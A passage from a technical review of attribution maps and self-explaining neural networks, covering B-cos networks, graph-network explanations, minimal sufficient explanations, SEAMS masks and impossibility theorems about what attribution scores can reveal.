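Normalisation layers have the same problem, because Böhle and colleagues treat the division in them as another fixed factor. If a layer normalises two numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, its second output is 1 whenever the second number is larger, no matter how much larger.

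| Input | Second output | Contributions with the division held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | −0.5 and 1.5 |
| (101, 103) | 1 | −50.5 and 51.5 |

Both breakdowns are exact, but the output depends only on which number is larger. In the second case, the scores make the output look like a small difference between two huge amounts. Input times gradient gives both numbers a score of 0, since small changes to either have no effect, so its scores don't add up to the output here. Real layers normalise many more numbers, and their outputs vary more, but adding the same amount to every number still changes the contributions without changing the output.

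### In defence of the B-cos map

Unlike the splits of x₁x₂, which were arbitrary, W(x) follows from the network's own weights. Böhle and colleagues stress that W(x) is the matrix the model effectively applies to the image, not just a convincing picture. Once the cosine factors are known, multiplying the layers together fully determines W(x).

This is a good reply to the charge that the map is invented, but it doesn't remove the choice of what to hold fixed. With B = 2, a unit's output is (w · x)²/‖x‖ whenever the dot product is positive, so the dot product appears twice. The B-cos map treats one appearance as the signal and the other as part of the factor that scales it, although the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

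Another reply, from *B-cos GNNs*, is that alignment gives the breakdown "genuine interpretive content beyond formal exactness", because W(x) records the directions the network has learned to respond to.

Alignment isn't informative by itself, though. The weights f(x)x/‖x‖² are perfectly aligned with every input but reveal only the network's output. Alignment is informative in a B-cos network because the learned weights stay the same from one input to the next, so they can match a photograph closely only if training has stored a similar pattern. Pictures of W(x) can therefore show what a network has learned, but alignment does not restore the omitted terms. In the two-layer example, W(x) at (3, 4) is perfectly aligned with the input, and the two exact maps still disagree.

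Alignment also helps with distractors, which are parts of the input that vary without carrying the relevant signal. They are a problem even for linear models, whose weights nobody disputes. Böhle and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on distractors by Kindermans and colleagues, *Learning how to explain neural networks*. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus some background, and x₂ is the background alone. A linear model can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 1 and the background is 5, x₁ contributes 6 and x₂ contributes −5.

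The map is exact, and the model did subtract x₂. But x₂ contains none of the signal, and a reader would probably mistake the −5 for strong evidence against the class. In a two-dimensional example, Böhle and colleagues found that raising B turned the weights towards the signal and suppressed the response to distractors. This makes the scores easier to interpret, at least where training has the same effect in a deep network.

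The best evidence for the B-cos map is that it scores higher than input times gradient in the grid pointing game. Böhle and colleagues compared the two on networks without biases or normalisation layers, where, by Euler's theorem, input times gradient also gives an exact breakdown of the output. Something other than exactness must therefore explain the B-cos map's higher score.

The game tests only where the positive scores fall. If x₁ in the single-unit example came from the correct image and x₂ from a neighbouring one, the B-cos map would get a perfect score, even though the neighbouring image determined the output.

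### Whether the map has to come before the prediction

Lobet and Chiaromonte object to B-cos maps on the grounds of immediate precedence. They point out that a B-cos network combines weights with the image only in its first layer, not in the last step before the prediction. The network also has to compute its last cosine factors to produce the output, so W(x) isn't complete until the output is practically known.

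A PiNet computes its coefficients before its output, so an engineer can change one, redo the final sum and see the logit change by the amount the map implies. A B-cos network never stores its map, W(x), so the engineer has no coefficient to change. Changing a pixel instead would usually change W(x) too.

A defender of B-cos networks can reply that a PiNet explains its prediction through coefficients but leaves the encoder and decoder that produce them unexplained. With a poor decoder, a PiNet predicted accurately from random-looking maps. A B-cos map includes the weights of every layer and leaves out only how the input set the scaling factors. It therefore covers more of the computation than a PiNet map, though the PiNet map has a more direct role in the prediction.

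Both kinds of map have the same gap. If a PiNet's features are its inputs, and one leaves aside its scale and constant, the product rule gives

∂f/∂xᵢ = πᵢ(x) + Σⱼ xⱼ ∂πⱼ/∂xᵢ

Only the first term appears on the map. In the earlier example, age affected the loan decision through the missing sum, by changing the coefficient on income.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained SENNs with a penalty that measures the gap between the weights and the gradient. For the two-layer B-cos example, the penalty would be 0.29, while the row of weights has a length of 0.94. Input times gradient is the better map of a B-cos network by this measure because its gap is zero, although it is the worse map by the standard of the grid game.

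Lobet and Chiaromonte's objection therefore shows that a B-cos map is a summary made after the computation. It doesn't show that the map is a rationalization, because every number in it comes from the weights and signals that the network used. A PiNet's map comes before the output, but that doesn't make it the reason for the output, as graph networks show most clearly.

### Graph networks that explain themselves

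Self-explaining graph networks explain each prediction with a subgraph, a selection of the graph's nodes and links. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested four of these networks on two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs. They measured sufficiency by whether the prediction stayed correct when the network received only the explanation, and necessity by whether it became wrong when the network received only the rest of the graph. They then repeated the measurements with random subgraphs of the same size.

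Excluding one network that failed to learn the artificial tasks, 14 combinations of network and dataset remained. On average, the network's own explanation was more sufficient than a random one in 11 of them, but more necessary in only 7. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs, and one dataset had only 188 molecules.

The most striking failure was on an artificial task where the label depends only on whether each graph contains a "house" or a ring of five nodes. One network, PIGNN+P, classified every graph correctly. Removing the subgraphs given as explanations changed its answer in only 1% of cases, while removing random subgraphs changed it in 50%.

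Three of the four networks compare the graph with prototypes, which are patterns learned from the training examples. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that such explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but become less so when software translates the prototypes into nodes and links. If so, the last step would be exact only in terms of the untranslated prototypes, which people can't read.

### Small explanations with zero faithfulness

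Other self-explaining networks have an extractor, which chooses a subgraph, and a classifier. These work like the selector and predictor that Jethani and colleagues studied. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that, under idealised assumptions including perfect accuracy, training such networks rewards a "trivial explanation", the smallest subgraph that gives the same prediction as the whole graph.

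Trivial explanations can fail to distinguish between different models. Consider two rules:

- **Rule 1:** answer yes if the graph contains a link.
- **Rule 2:** answer yes if every node has a link.

When both rules give the same answer, they have the same trivial explanations, because a single link is enough to get a yes from either rule and a single node is enough to get a no. Azzolin and colleagues add that the explanations collected from many graphs are also the same for both rules. A global explanation built from them would therefore be just as uninformative.

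An explanation can even show the wrong node. Suppose a graph has three nodes and only the first two are linked. Rule 2 gives the answer no because the third has no link. But any of the three nodes, taken by itself, also has no link and gets the same answer, so the explanation could just as well be the first node.

Azzolin and colleagues also prove that a trivial explanation can have zero faithfulness. They define faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero. Under Rule 1, one link of a triangle is fully sufficient for a yes. Its necessity is zero because the other two links remain after its removal, so its faithfulness is also zero.

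This theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because the link is a reason for the answer, though not the only one. An explanation of Rule 1 would need to include all three links to score above zero. The result is more favourable for tasks that involve detecting a particular pattern, where Azzolin and colleagues prove that a trivial explanation of a positive answer guarantees that restoring any other part of the graph leaves the answer unchanged. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another.

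### Explanations made of irrelevant parts

A result from 2026 is harder to dismiss. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, created graphs of red and blue nodes, with the label "yes" if blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are therefore useless for telling the labels apart. A self-explaining network can still get every answer right in this way:

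1. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes.
2. It selects the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and the green node otherwise.
3. The classifier answers "yes" to violet and "no" to green.

The explanation comes before the prediction and is all the classifier uses, yet it is unrelated to the reason for the answer. This is an extreme form of the encoding that Jethani and colleagues described. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such explanations can achieve the best possible value of the training objective for five published designs, including GSAT. Swapping the two colours gives an equally good network with the opposite explanations.

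They then deliberately trained three kinds of network to display irrelevant parts of the input. GSAT learned to highlight background pixels when classifying handwritten digits, and its accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.8%. The method worked in 11 of 12 combinations of network and task, and on the twelfth it worked for data similar to the training data. A company could use it to hide a model's reliance on a protected characteristic. In another experiment, networks learned to show explanations close to those people would give, while also relying on features the explanations left out.

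Similar explanations also appeared without any such manipulation. The last column below shows how many explanations failed a new test called EST.

| Network and task | Accuracy | Typical explanation | Failed EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, red and blue nodes | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes | 86.8% |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8% | Background | 99.5% |
| DIR, film reviews | 82.5% | Punctuation and common words | 49.5% |
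| GSAT, digits | 94.7% | The digit | 2.4% |
| SMGNN, film reviews | 83.0% | Emotional words | 4.3% |

The researchers chose settings that encourage small explanations, and for DIR they allowed far fewer nodes than usual. The table therefore shows that ordinary training can produce such explanations, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

Existing tests often miss them. If the network receives only the green node, the numbers of red and blue nodes are tied at zero. The tie counts as "no", so the extractor selects green and the answer stays the same. A test that only removes everything outside the explanation would therefore pass it as sufficient. EST tries many graphs between the explanation and the full graph, and rejects the explanation if any of them changes the prediction.

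With 50 attempts per graph, EST rejected about half of the deliberately bad explanations for the coloured nodes and the film reviews, and at least 94% of those for the digits and the molecules. It can wrongly reject a good explanation because a partial graph is unusual input for the network. It also can't detect irrelevant parts in an explanation that includes the relevant ones.

Making explanations larger brings back that second problem. According to *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, explanations keep redundant parts when training only weakly favors conciseness, so networks trained from different random starting points explain the same prediction differently. Combining several networks reduces the harm. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) studies a related inconsistency, in which a single network's scores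 for the links can change when it receives its own explanation as input.

B-cos graph networks have no separate extractor that could learn a colour code. But the unit whose constant input received all the credit is a close counterpart of the green and violet nodes, so an exact map could in principle have the same fault. In *B-cos GNNs*, the maps for three tasks largely matched the nodes known to determine the answer. This is reassuring for those tasks, but the evidence comes from comparing the maps with nodes known in advance, not from the exactness of the sums.

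## Decisions with several sufficient explanations

The scores in a map can add up exactly to the output without showing how the parts of the input worked together, or whether the network had more evidence than it needed. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) gives the example of a photograph of a school bus. The network stayed confident when it received only the region that a heatmap highlighted, and also when it received everything except that region.

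In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2021) used this observation to object to the usual practice of making one heatmap per image. They argue that a single map gives an incomplete understanding of a classification because many other maps often explain it equally well.

Showing only one of several sufficient explanations can make a decision look better justified than it is. Suppose a network would answer "wolf" from the animal's face alone, and also from the snow alone. A map that highlights only the face makes the answer look well founded, but it doesn't show that the network would have given the same answer without the face.

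### Sufficient and necessary regions

Shitole and colleagues count a region as sufficient if the network keeps at least 90% of its original confidence when it receives only that region. They define a minimal sufficient explanation as a region N that meets two conditions:

f(N) ≥ 0.9 × f(I)

f(n) < 0.9 × f(I) for every smaller region n inside N

where f(I) is the probability of the predicted class for the whole image, and f(N) is its probability when only N is visible. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of N would be enough. One image can therefore have several minimal sufficient explanations, and they can differ in size.

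The highlighted part of the school bus was sufficient but not necessary, since the network gave the same answer without it. A region can also be necessary but not sufficient, for example when it is one of two patches that the network needs together.

With several minimal sufficient explanations, a decision takes the form of an "or" of "ands". For example, a classifier might follow this rule:

wolf = (ears and muzzle) or (snow and trees)

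Each bracket is one minimal sufficient explanation. No single patch is necessary, because hiding the ears still leaves the snow and trees. Changing the answer requires hiding at least one patch from each bracket, such as the ears and the snow.

A heatmap cannot show the "or". Suppose the output is 1 for "wolf" and 0 otherwise, and SHAP treats hidden patches as absent. The table compares this classifier with two others that use the same four patches.

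| What "wolf" requires | SHAP score of each patch | Minimal sufficient explanations | Fewest patches to hide to change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four patches | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Ears and muzzle, or snow and trees | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Any one of the four | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |

All three maps are identical and complete, yet the snow alone is enough for the last classifier to predict "wolf" and is useless by itself in the other two.

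Testing a region for sufficiency can also confirm that a network relies on a shortcut. The Oregon State team trained a network on more than 10,000 images to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Some of its heatmaps highlighted printed characters in the corner of the X-ray. The team then blurred everything in an image except a character, and the network still classified it as COVID-19. The network's performance on new data improved significantly after the team removed the characters from the images.

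### Searching a grid of patches

To find minimal sufficient explanations, Shitole and colleagues divided each image into a seven-by-seven grid. The 49 patches have about 560 trillion possible combinations, far too many to test, so the researchers used beam search, which follows only the most promising ones:

1. Start with a few small sets of patches, using an ordinary heatmap as a guide.
2. Extend each set by one patch in several different ways.
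3. Show the network each new set with the rest of the image hidden, and record its confidence.
4. Keep the sets with the highest confidence and discard the others. The number kept is the width of the search.
5. Repeat until the sets reach 90% of the original confidence.

They ran the search on 50,000 ImageNet images, using a VGG network. For 80% of the images, it found a sufficient explanation of at most ten patches, about a fifth of the picture. The ten patches that Grad-CAM scored highest were sufficient for only about 50% of the images. The search has an advantage here because it checks the network's confidence at every step, while Grad-CAM ranks the patches once and wasn't designed to find the smallest sufficient set. The team's later review repeats the 80% figure but gives the sample as 5,000 images.

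The number of explanations per image is less certain. It depends on how different two sets must be to count as separate explanations, since two sets of seven patches that share six of them hardly represent different reasons. The researchers counted in two ways, allowing either no shared patches or one. These are the average numbers per image:

| Network | Shared patches allowed | Search width 3 | Search width 15 |
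|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0 | 1.72 | 1.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| VGG | 1 | 4.18 | 4.51 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 3.27 | 3.41 |

A wider search finds more, so a narrow one must be missing some.

These averages conflict with another table in the paper, in which 79% of images have just one explanation. To raise the average to 1.87, the other 21% would need more than five non-overlapping explanations on average. The most common number would also be one, but for VGG at width 15 it was two.

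*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that about 30% of images have more than one explanation when explanations may share one patch. This is compatible with the 79% but not with the averages. For VGG at width 15 under the same rule, the most common number of explanations was three, which would be impossible if 70% of images had at most one. The published paper's abstract gives no figure, only "many images". The evidence is enough to conclude that a sizeable minority of images have several explanations, but not that the typical image does.

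### Structured attention graphs

A list of sufficient regions doesn't show which patches matter most within each region. Shitole and colleagues therefore designed the structured attention graph, a diagram of partly hidden versions of the image with the network's confidence in each. A program builds it as follows:

1. Choose three minimal sufficient explanations that overlap as little as possible, and put them at the top.
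2. Below each one, show the versions with one more patch removed, along with the network's confidence.
3. Continue removing patches, but don't go below any version whose confidence is under 40%.

If confidence drops sharply from one version to the next, the removed patch mattered in that combination. In a seashore photograph, VGG wrongly classified a fence as a shopping cart. VGG's confidence in "shopping cart" was above 83% when the fence and its reflection in the water were both visible, and 52% when only the fence was. The reflection alone wasn't enough for that answer. An ordinary heatmap could highlight both, but it wouldn't show that the reflection counted only as support for the fence.

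The researchers tested the graphs on 60 engineering students, randomly divided into three groups. Each student answered questions about ten images. In each question, the student saw two partly hidden versions of an image and predicted which one the network would more confidently assign to its original class. The students answered first without an explanation and then with a graph or a heatmap, depending on their group.

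| Explanation | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS, a heatmap method from the same team | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 |

Guessing would give a score of 5, and the team's review puts the average without any explanation at 57%. The heatmaps therefore didn't help, while the graphs helped a great deal. With graphs, students were less confident when they were wrong than when they were right, but with heatmaps their confidence was about the same either way.

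However, the task strongly favoured the graphs, because the questions were about hidden patches and a graph shows the network's confidence with various patches hidden. A heatmap shows no such confidences. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. They still had to reason from similar combinations, because the exact ones in the questions did not appear in the graphs. The team also says that the study focused on images with several explanations, for which a single map should do worst.

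Another 40 students tested two reduced versions. One group had the graph without the clicking, and the other had only the three top images with the clicking. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students with the full version. Students who had the graph without clicking still scored higher than those with heatmaps, so the clicking can't account for the whole advantage.

Several maps also take longer to read than one. Students spent about 70% more time with the graphs than with heatmaps. With an earlier design, they took 140% longer than with no explanation and their answers didn't improve, because they spent much of their time matching the patches in the question to those in the graph. Highlighting the similar images cut the response time by 30% and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%. The graphs also take longer to compute, at about 21 seconds each with a search width of 5, compared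 with less than 4 for Grad-CAM.

### Problems with hiding patches

A network learns from whole photographs, so its response to a few visible patches may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary images. The result also depends on how the other patches are hidden. When Shitole and colleagues blurred them instead of blacking them out, they could explain more images with the same number of visible patches. They suspect that black patches create false edges, which lower the network's confidence. But if the blur is too weak, a region may seem sufficient only because the network is still using information from the blurred surroundings. They therefore check that the network's confidence is close to zero when the whole image is blurred.

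The coarse grid is a compromise between detail and the risk of adversarial masks, which are patterns of hidden pixels that change the output by disrupting the network without revealing what it normally uses. On a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, each patch is 32 pixels wide, so a bird's eye and the leaves behind it can fall in the same patch. Finer masks would separate them, but they make adversarial masks easier to find.

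The 90% threshold also applies to the network's confidence in a class, not to its decision. In the earlier example of a photograph with a guitar and a Labrador, the network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 32%. A region that gave this class 29% would count as sufficient, even if it also gave "Labrador" 60% and so changed the network's answer.

The "or" of "ands" also assumes that revealing more of an image never lowers the network's confidence, which Shitole and colleagues consider reasonable. But *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) shows examples in which a few patches produced higher confidence than the full image. Something in the hidden part must have counted against the class. A complete rule would need an "unless" as well as an "or", for example "ears and muzzle, unless there is a collar". Minimal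 sufficient explanations leave out such evidence, but a heatmap with negative scores can show it.

### How networks combine evidence

Jiang and colleagues used the same search to compare types of network, and distinguished disjunctive networks from compositional ones. A disjunctive network needs only a few patches and can use a different set if some are missing. A compositional network bases its confidence on many patches together, so losing one lowers the confidence only slightly.

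To tell them apart, the researchers removed patches from each minimal sufficient explanation and counted the remaining subsets that still gave at least half the original confidence. They call these subsets sub-explanations. A large number of sub-explanations indicates a compositional network. The table gives averages per image for 5,000 ImageNet images.

| Network | Explanations | Patches in each | Sub-explanations |
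|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, with newer training methods | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with features of transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, a transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt have far more sub-explanations than the other networks. The number of explanations follows a less consistent pattern. The two older convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet50, have the fewest explanations, although Jiang and colleagues associate convolutional networks with many small explanations. ConvNeXt has both many small explanations and many sub-explanations, so a network can be disjunctive and compositional at the same time.

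Each extra patch in an explanation doubles its number of subsets. This could exaggerate the transformers' lead, and a few images with very large explanations could dominate the averages. Explanation size can't easily account for ConvNeXt's result, though, because its explanations are about as small as those of the newer ResNet.

The researchers expected the difference to come from attention or from the size of the area that each unit responds to. Reducing that area lowered the number of sub-explanations by about 40%. Changing the normalisation layers of the reduced networks had a much larger effect:

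| Normalisation | Sub-explanations, ConvNeXt | Sub-explanations, Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Group | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Batch | 673 | 943 |

Switching from layer to batch normalisation removed almost 80% of the sub-explanations in both networks. In ConvNeXt, the number of explanations and their average size hardly changed, so size doesn't explain the drop. Layer and group normalisation rescale channels together, but batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, which Jiang and colleagues suggest allows a few strong channels to dominate the prediction.

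They describe the evidence in a network with batch normalisation as closer to logical "ands" and "ors" than to a sum. A heatmap presents the evidence as a sum, so it should distort the decisions of such a network more than those of a compositional one. How much a single map leaves out would then depend partly on whether the network uses batch normalisation, a design choice unrelated to explanation.

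The researchers also tested whether different networks use the same image regions. They made a heatmap for one network, revealed the pixels to another network starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the second network's confidence. Maps from VGG19 and the older ResNet worked well on every type of network, but maps from ConvNeXt worked much less well on VGG19 and the older ResNet. This suggests that the older networks rely on a narrower set of features, which newer networks also use.

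### Finding sufficient pixels

A method from July 2026 looks for sufficient evidence pixel by pixel instead of on a grid. In SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced, each pixel has a mask value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible). The program adjusts these values over up to 2,000 steps to minimise

loss = ‖g(masked image) − g(original image)‖² + 2α

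where g is the output to preserve, such as the probability of a class, and α controls how much of the image can stay visible. The first term keeps the output the same, and the second makes the mask small. Most mask values end up close to 0 or 1.

SEAMS fills the hidden area with a mix of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the image. At each step it randomly crops, rotates and recolours the result so that the mask can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. It makes a separate mask for each class. For a photograph of a sundae, the mask for "ice cream" covered the white scoop and the mask for "chocolate sauce" covered the brown sauce.

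Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with other methods, including DAVE and LeGrad, which are attribution methods for transformers, and iGOS++, a successor to I-GOS. They measured sufficiency by keeping only the 10% of pixels with the highest scores. They also removed the highest-scoring pixels in stages and averaged the remaining probability, which comes closer to a test of necessity. In both tests, they filled in the removed pixels by interpolating from those left.

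| Method | Probability with only the top 10% kept (higher is better) | Average probability as top pixels are removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2% | 39.7% |
| DAVE | 56.4% | 64.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| iGOS++ | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| LeGrad | 26.0% | 23.2% |

SEAMS did best at finding sufficient pixels, which it was built to do. LeGrad did worst of these five on that test but best on the other, so the conflict between criteria that Shanklin and colleagues constructed by hand also occurs in practice.

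Redundant evidence probably explains part of SEAMS's weaker result when pixels are removed. In photographs of several similar objects, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS tends to keep one or a few and hide the rest. If the chosen strawberry is removed, the network can still recognise the others. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this behaviour as a direct consequence of looking for sufficient evidence, not as a limitation. But the mask alone doesn't show that another strawberry would have worked equally well. DAVE highlights all the strawberries but doesn't show that one is enough.

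A high score on the sufficiency test may partly reflect how widely a method spreads its pixels, because interpolating between scattered pixels restores much of the picture. On a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, keeping a random 10% of pixels preserved a probability of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS and 28.3% for Integrated Gradients.

The masks also depend on what fills the hidden area. Across ten images, the average probability of the class was 93% when the fill was a blurred copy of the image, but 68% when it was plain grey. For a photograph of a coucal, a bird, the probability was 100% with the blurred fill and 26% with the grey one. Trędowicz and colleagues accept that the visible pixels are sufficient only in combination with the fill.

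When they repeated the optimisation from five random starting points, the masks for a given network were similar, with a correlation of about 0.84. Masks for ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny had a correlation of only 0.27. They conclude that the two networks rely on different evidence. However, they also tested each network with the other's masks, again keeping 10% of the pixels:

| Source of the pixels | Probability on ViT-S/16 | Probability on ConvNeXt-Tiny |
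|---|---|---|
| Mask made for ViT-S/16 | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Mask made for ConvNeXt-Tiny | 60.3% | 67.7% |
| Random pixels | 51.6% | 43.9% |

ConvNeXt did better with its own masks, but the transformer did at least as well with ConvNeXt's masks as with its own. So two largely different sets of pixels were about equally sufficient for the transformer. Repeated runs gave stable results, but an optimiser can keep finding the same sufficient set even when others exist.

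## What a map can tell about changed inputs

A reason for one decision usually has implications for others. If a lender refuses a loan because of low income, the applicant will assume that a higher income would have helped. An attribution map scores only the input the model received, so it supports such an inference only together with some knowledge of how the model treats other inputs.

Because the loan model is linear, its weight on income is the same at every income level. The first applicant's income was 10 thousand below average and had a SHAP score of −0.5, so the weight is 0.05 per thousand. The applicant's logit was −1.6, so another 32 thousand of income would bring it to zero, and the lender would approve the applicant at any income above 72 thousand.

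Even here, the scores are easy to misread. Debt contributed most to the refusal, with a score of −1.5, but reducing debt to the average would raise the logit only to −0.1, so the lender would still refuse.

### Three models with the same score

For nonlinear models, a score no longer implies a weight. Consider three models with a single feature t, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

- **Model A:** f(t) = t
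- **Model B:** f(t) = 4t up to t = 0.5, then 3 − 2t
- **Model C:** f(t) = t up to t = 1.1, then 3.3 − 2t

| Model | Attribution | Gradient at 1 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Output at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The attribution is 1 for every model because completeness requires it to equal f(1) − f(0). For model B, Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 4 over the first half of the line and −2 over the second, which also gives 1. Yet raising the feature above 1 increases the output of A and decreases that of B. The gradient differs between A and B but is the same for A and C, whose outputs are identical up to 1.1 and then diverge.

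In all three models, the score of 1 equals the drop in output that would result from resetting the feature to its baseline. When features interact, a feature's score can differ from this drop. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½, but resetting either one lowers the output by 1. Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the drop from resetting all the features together.

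For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero, which is the right answer for someone who wants to know whether a slightly higher x would help. Sundararajan and colleagues counted this zero as a failure when they used the example to motivate Integrated Gradients.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps.

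They frame the use of a map as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone wants to know whether a certain increase in a feature would raise the output or lower it. They can use any rule to turn the map into an answer, even one that involves chance. Two probabilities measure how good the rule is:

- **Sensitivity:** how often it answers "raises" when that is correct, for the model on which it does worst.
- **Specificity:** how often it answers "lowers" when that is correct, again for the worst model.

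Somebody who ignores the map and answers "raises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear map can do better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

For example, models A and B have the same score, so a rule that answers "raises" 70% of the time when given that score is right 70% of the time for A and 30% for B. The same construction works with many features. In a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, SHAP and Integrated Gradients score each feature by the change in its own function from the baseline, so replacing function A with function B for one feature leaves every score on the map unchanged.

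The theorem assumes that the possible models include functions that bend near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, since a few linear pieces are enough. The theorem also assumes that the baseline can lie outside the neighbourhood of the input. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, A would score 0.1 and B −0.2, and both signs would be right.

Built-in maps don't avoid the difficulty, since changing an input with a score of zero can still change a B-cos unit's output.

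### What the theorem leaves open

The main result concerns the worst case, and its proof relies on models chosen to make the map fail. Real training might rarely produce such models. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time when the model is drawn at random from a particular family, and they ran experiments on neural networks trained on eight datasets.

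The experiments tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on two practical tasks: finding a change that would improve a person's outcome (recourse), and checking whether the model's output responds to a feature that should be irrelevant (identifying spurious features). Both methods often did little better than guessing. These results matter more for practice than the theorem does, because nobody had designed the networks to mislead.

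The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. It also does not apply to questions about infinitesimal changes, for which the gradient is correct by definition. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can also be accurate for small enough changes, but how small depends on the model. For model C, the gradient is reliable up to 1.1 and misleading soon after.

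In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how much a user has to know about a model before an explanation of one decision adds anything. They start with all the models the user considers possible, keep those that make the observed prediction, and then keep only those that would also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step rules out some of the ways the model might classify a random sample of other inputs.

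| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with small gradients and little curvature |
| An input that gets a different decision | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope |
| SHAP | All decision trees | Trees of small depth |
| Anchor, a rule that usually gives the same decision | All decision trees | Trees of small depth |

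The results cover tabular data. A short calculation shows why limited curvature helps. Suppose the gradient at the input is 1 and the slope can change by at most K per unit. Raising the feature by δ then changes the output by at least

δ − Kδ²/2

which is positive for any increase smaller than 2/K. If K is 0.5, the user can be sure that every increase of less than 4 helps. Without a limit on K, the gradient guarantees nothing at any fixed distance.

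Explaining more decisions doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, and they suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model is. For instance, a lender could publish a proven limit on how quickly the effect of income can change. The map would then support conclusions about other incomes, though much of the support would come from the limit.

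### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the changed inputs. For a single change, this takes one evaluation and no attribution method.

Most of the effort goes into defining the question. The first loan applicant earns 40 thousand, has been in the job for two years and has debts of 18 thousand, or 45% of income. For this applicant, "with a higher income" could mean several things.

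| Change | Logit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 75, nothing else in the table changes | 0.15 | Approve |
| Income of 75 in a new job, so zero years in the job | −0.25 | Refuse |
| Income of 75 in the same job, with debts still at 18 thousand, now 24% of income | 2.25 | Approve |

The model gives an exact output for each version, but someone who knows how incomes and debts work has to choose between them. The baseline of an attribution map reflects a comparable choice, which the reader usually doesn't notice.

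Questions about a range of changes require sampling. To find out how often small changes to a person's data would raise their score, an analyst can draw such changes at random and count how many raise it. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 evaluations are enough to estimate this share within one percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues give a similar figure, about 20,000, for their own procedure. In their view, such repeated evaluation can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex, once the task is clear.

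Sampling requires access to the model, which an applicant rarely has. It can also miss rare exceptions, so a result of 99% doesn't guarantee that a particular change will help.

### Useful advice and stable maps

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that in general no single attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust, even when the model is completely known. Recourse sensitivity means that the map points towards a useful change whenever one is within the person's reach. Robustness means that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the map.

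Suppose a model uses one feature and accepts anyone whose value is at least 1 or at most −1, and people can change their value by up to 1. Someone at 0.1 can get accepted only by raising their value, so their attribution score should be positive, while someone at −0.1 can get accepted only by lowering it, so their score should be negative. If the score varies smoothly between them, it must be zero for someone in between, who then gets no advice even though they could change their value enough to be accepted.

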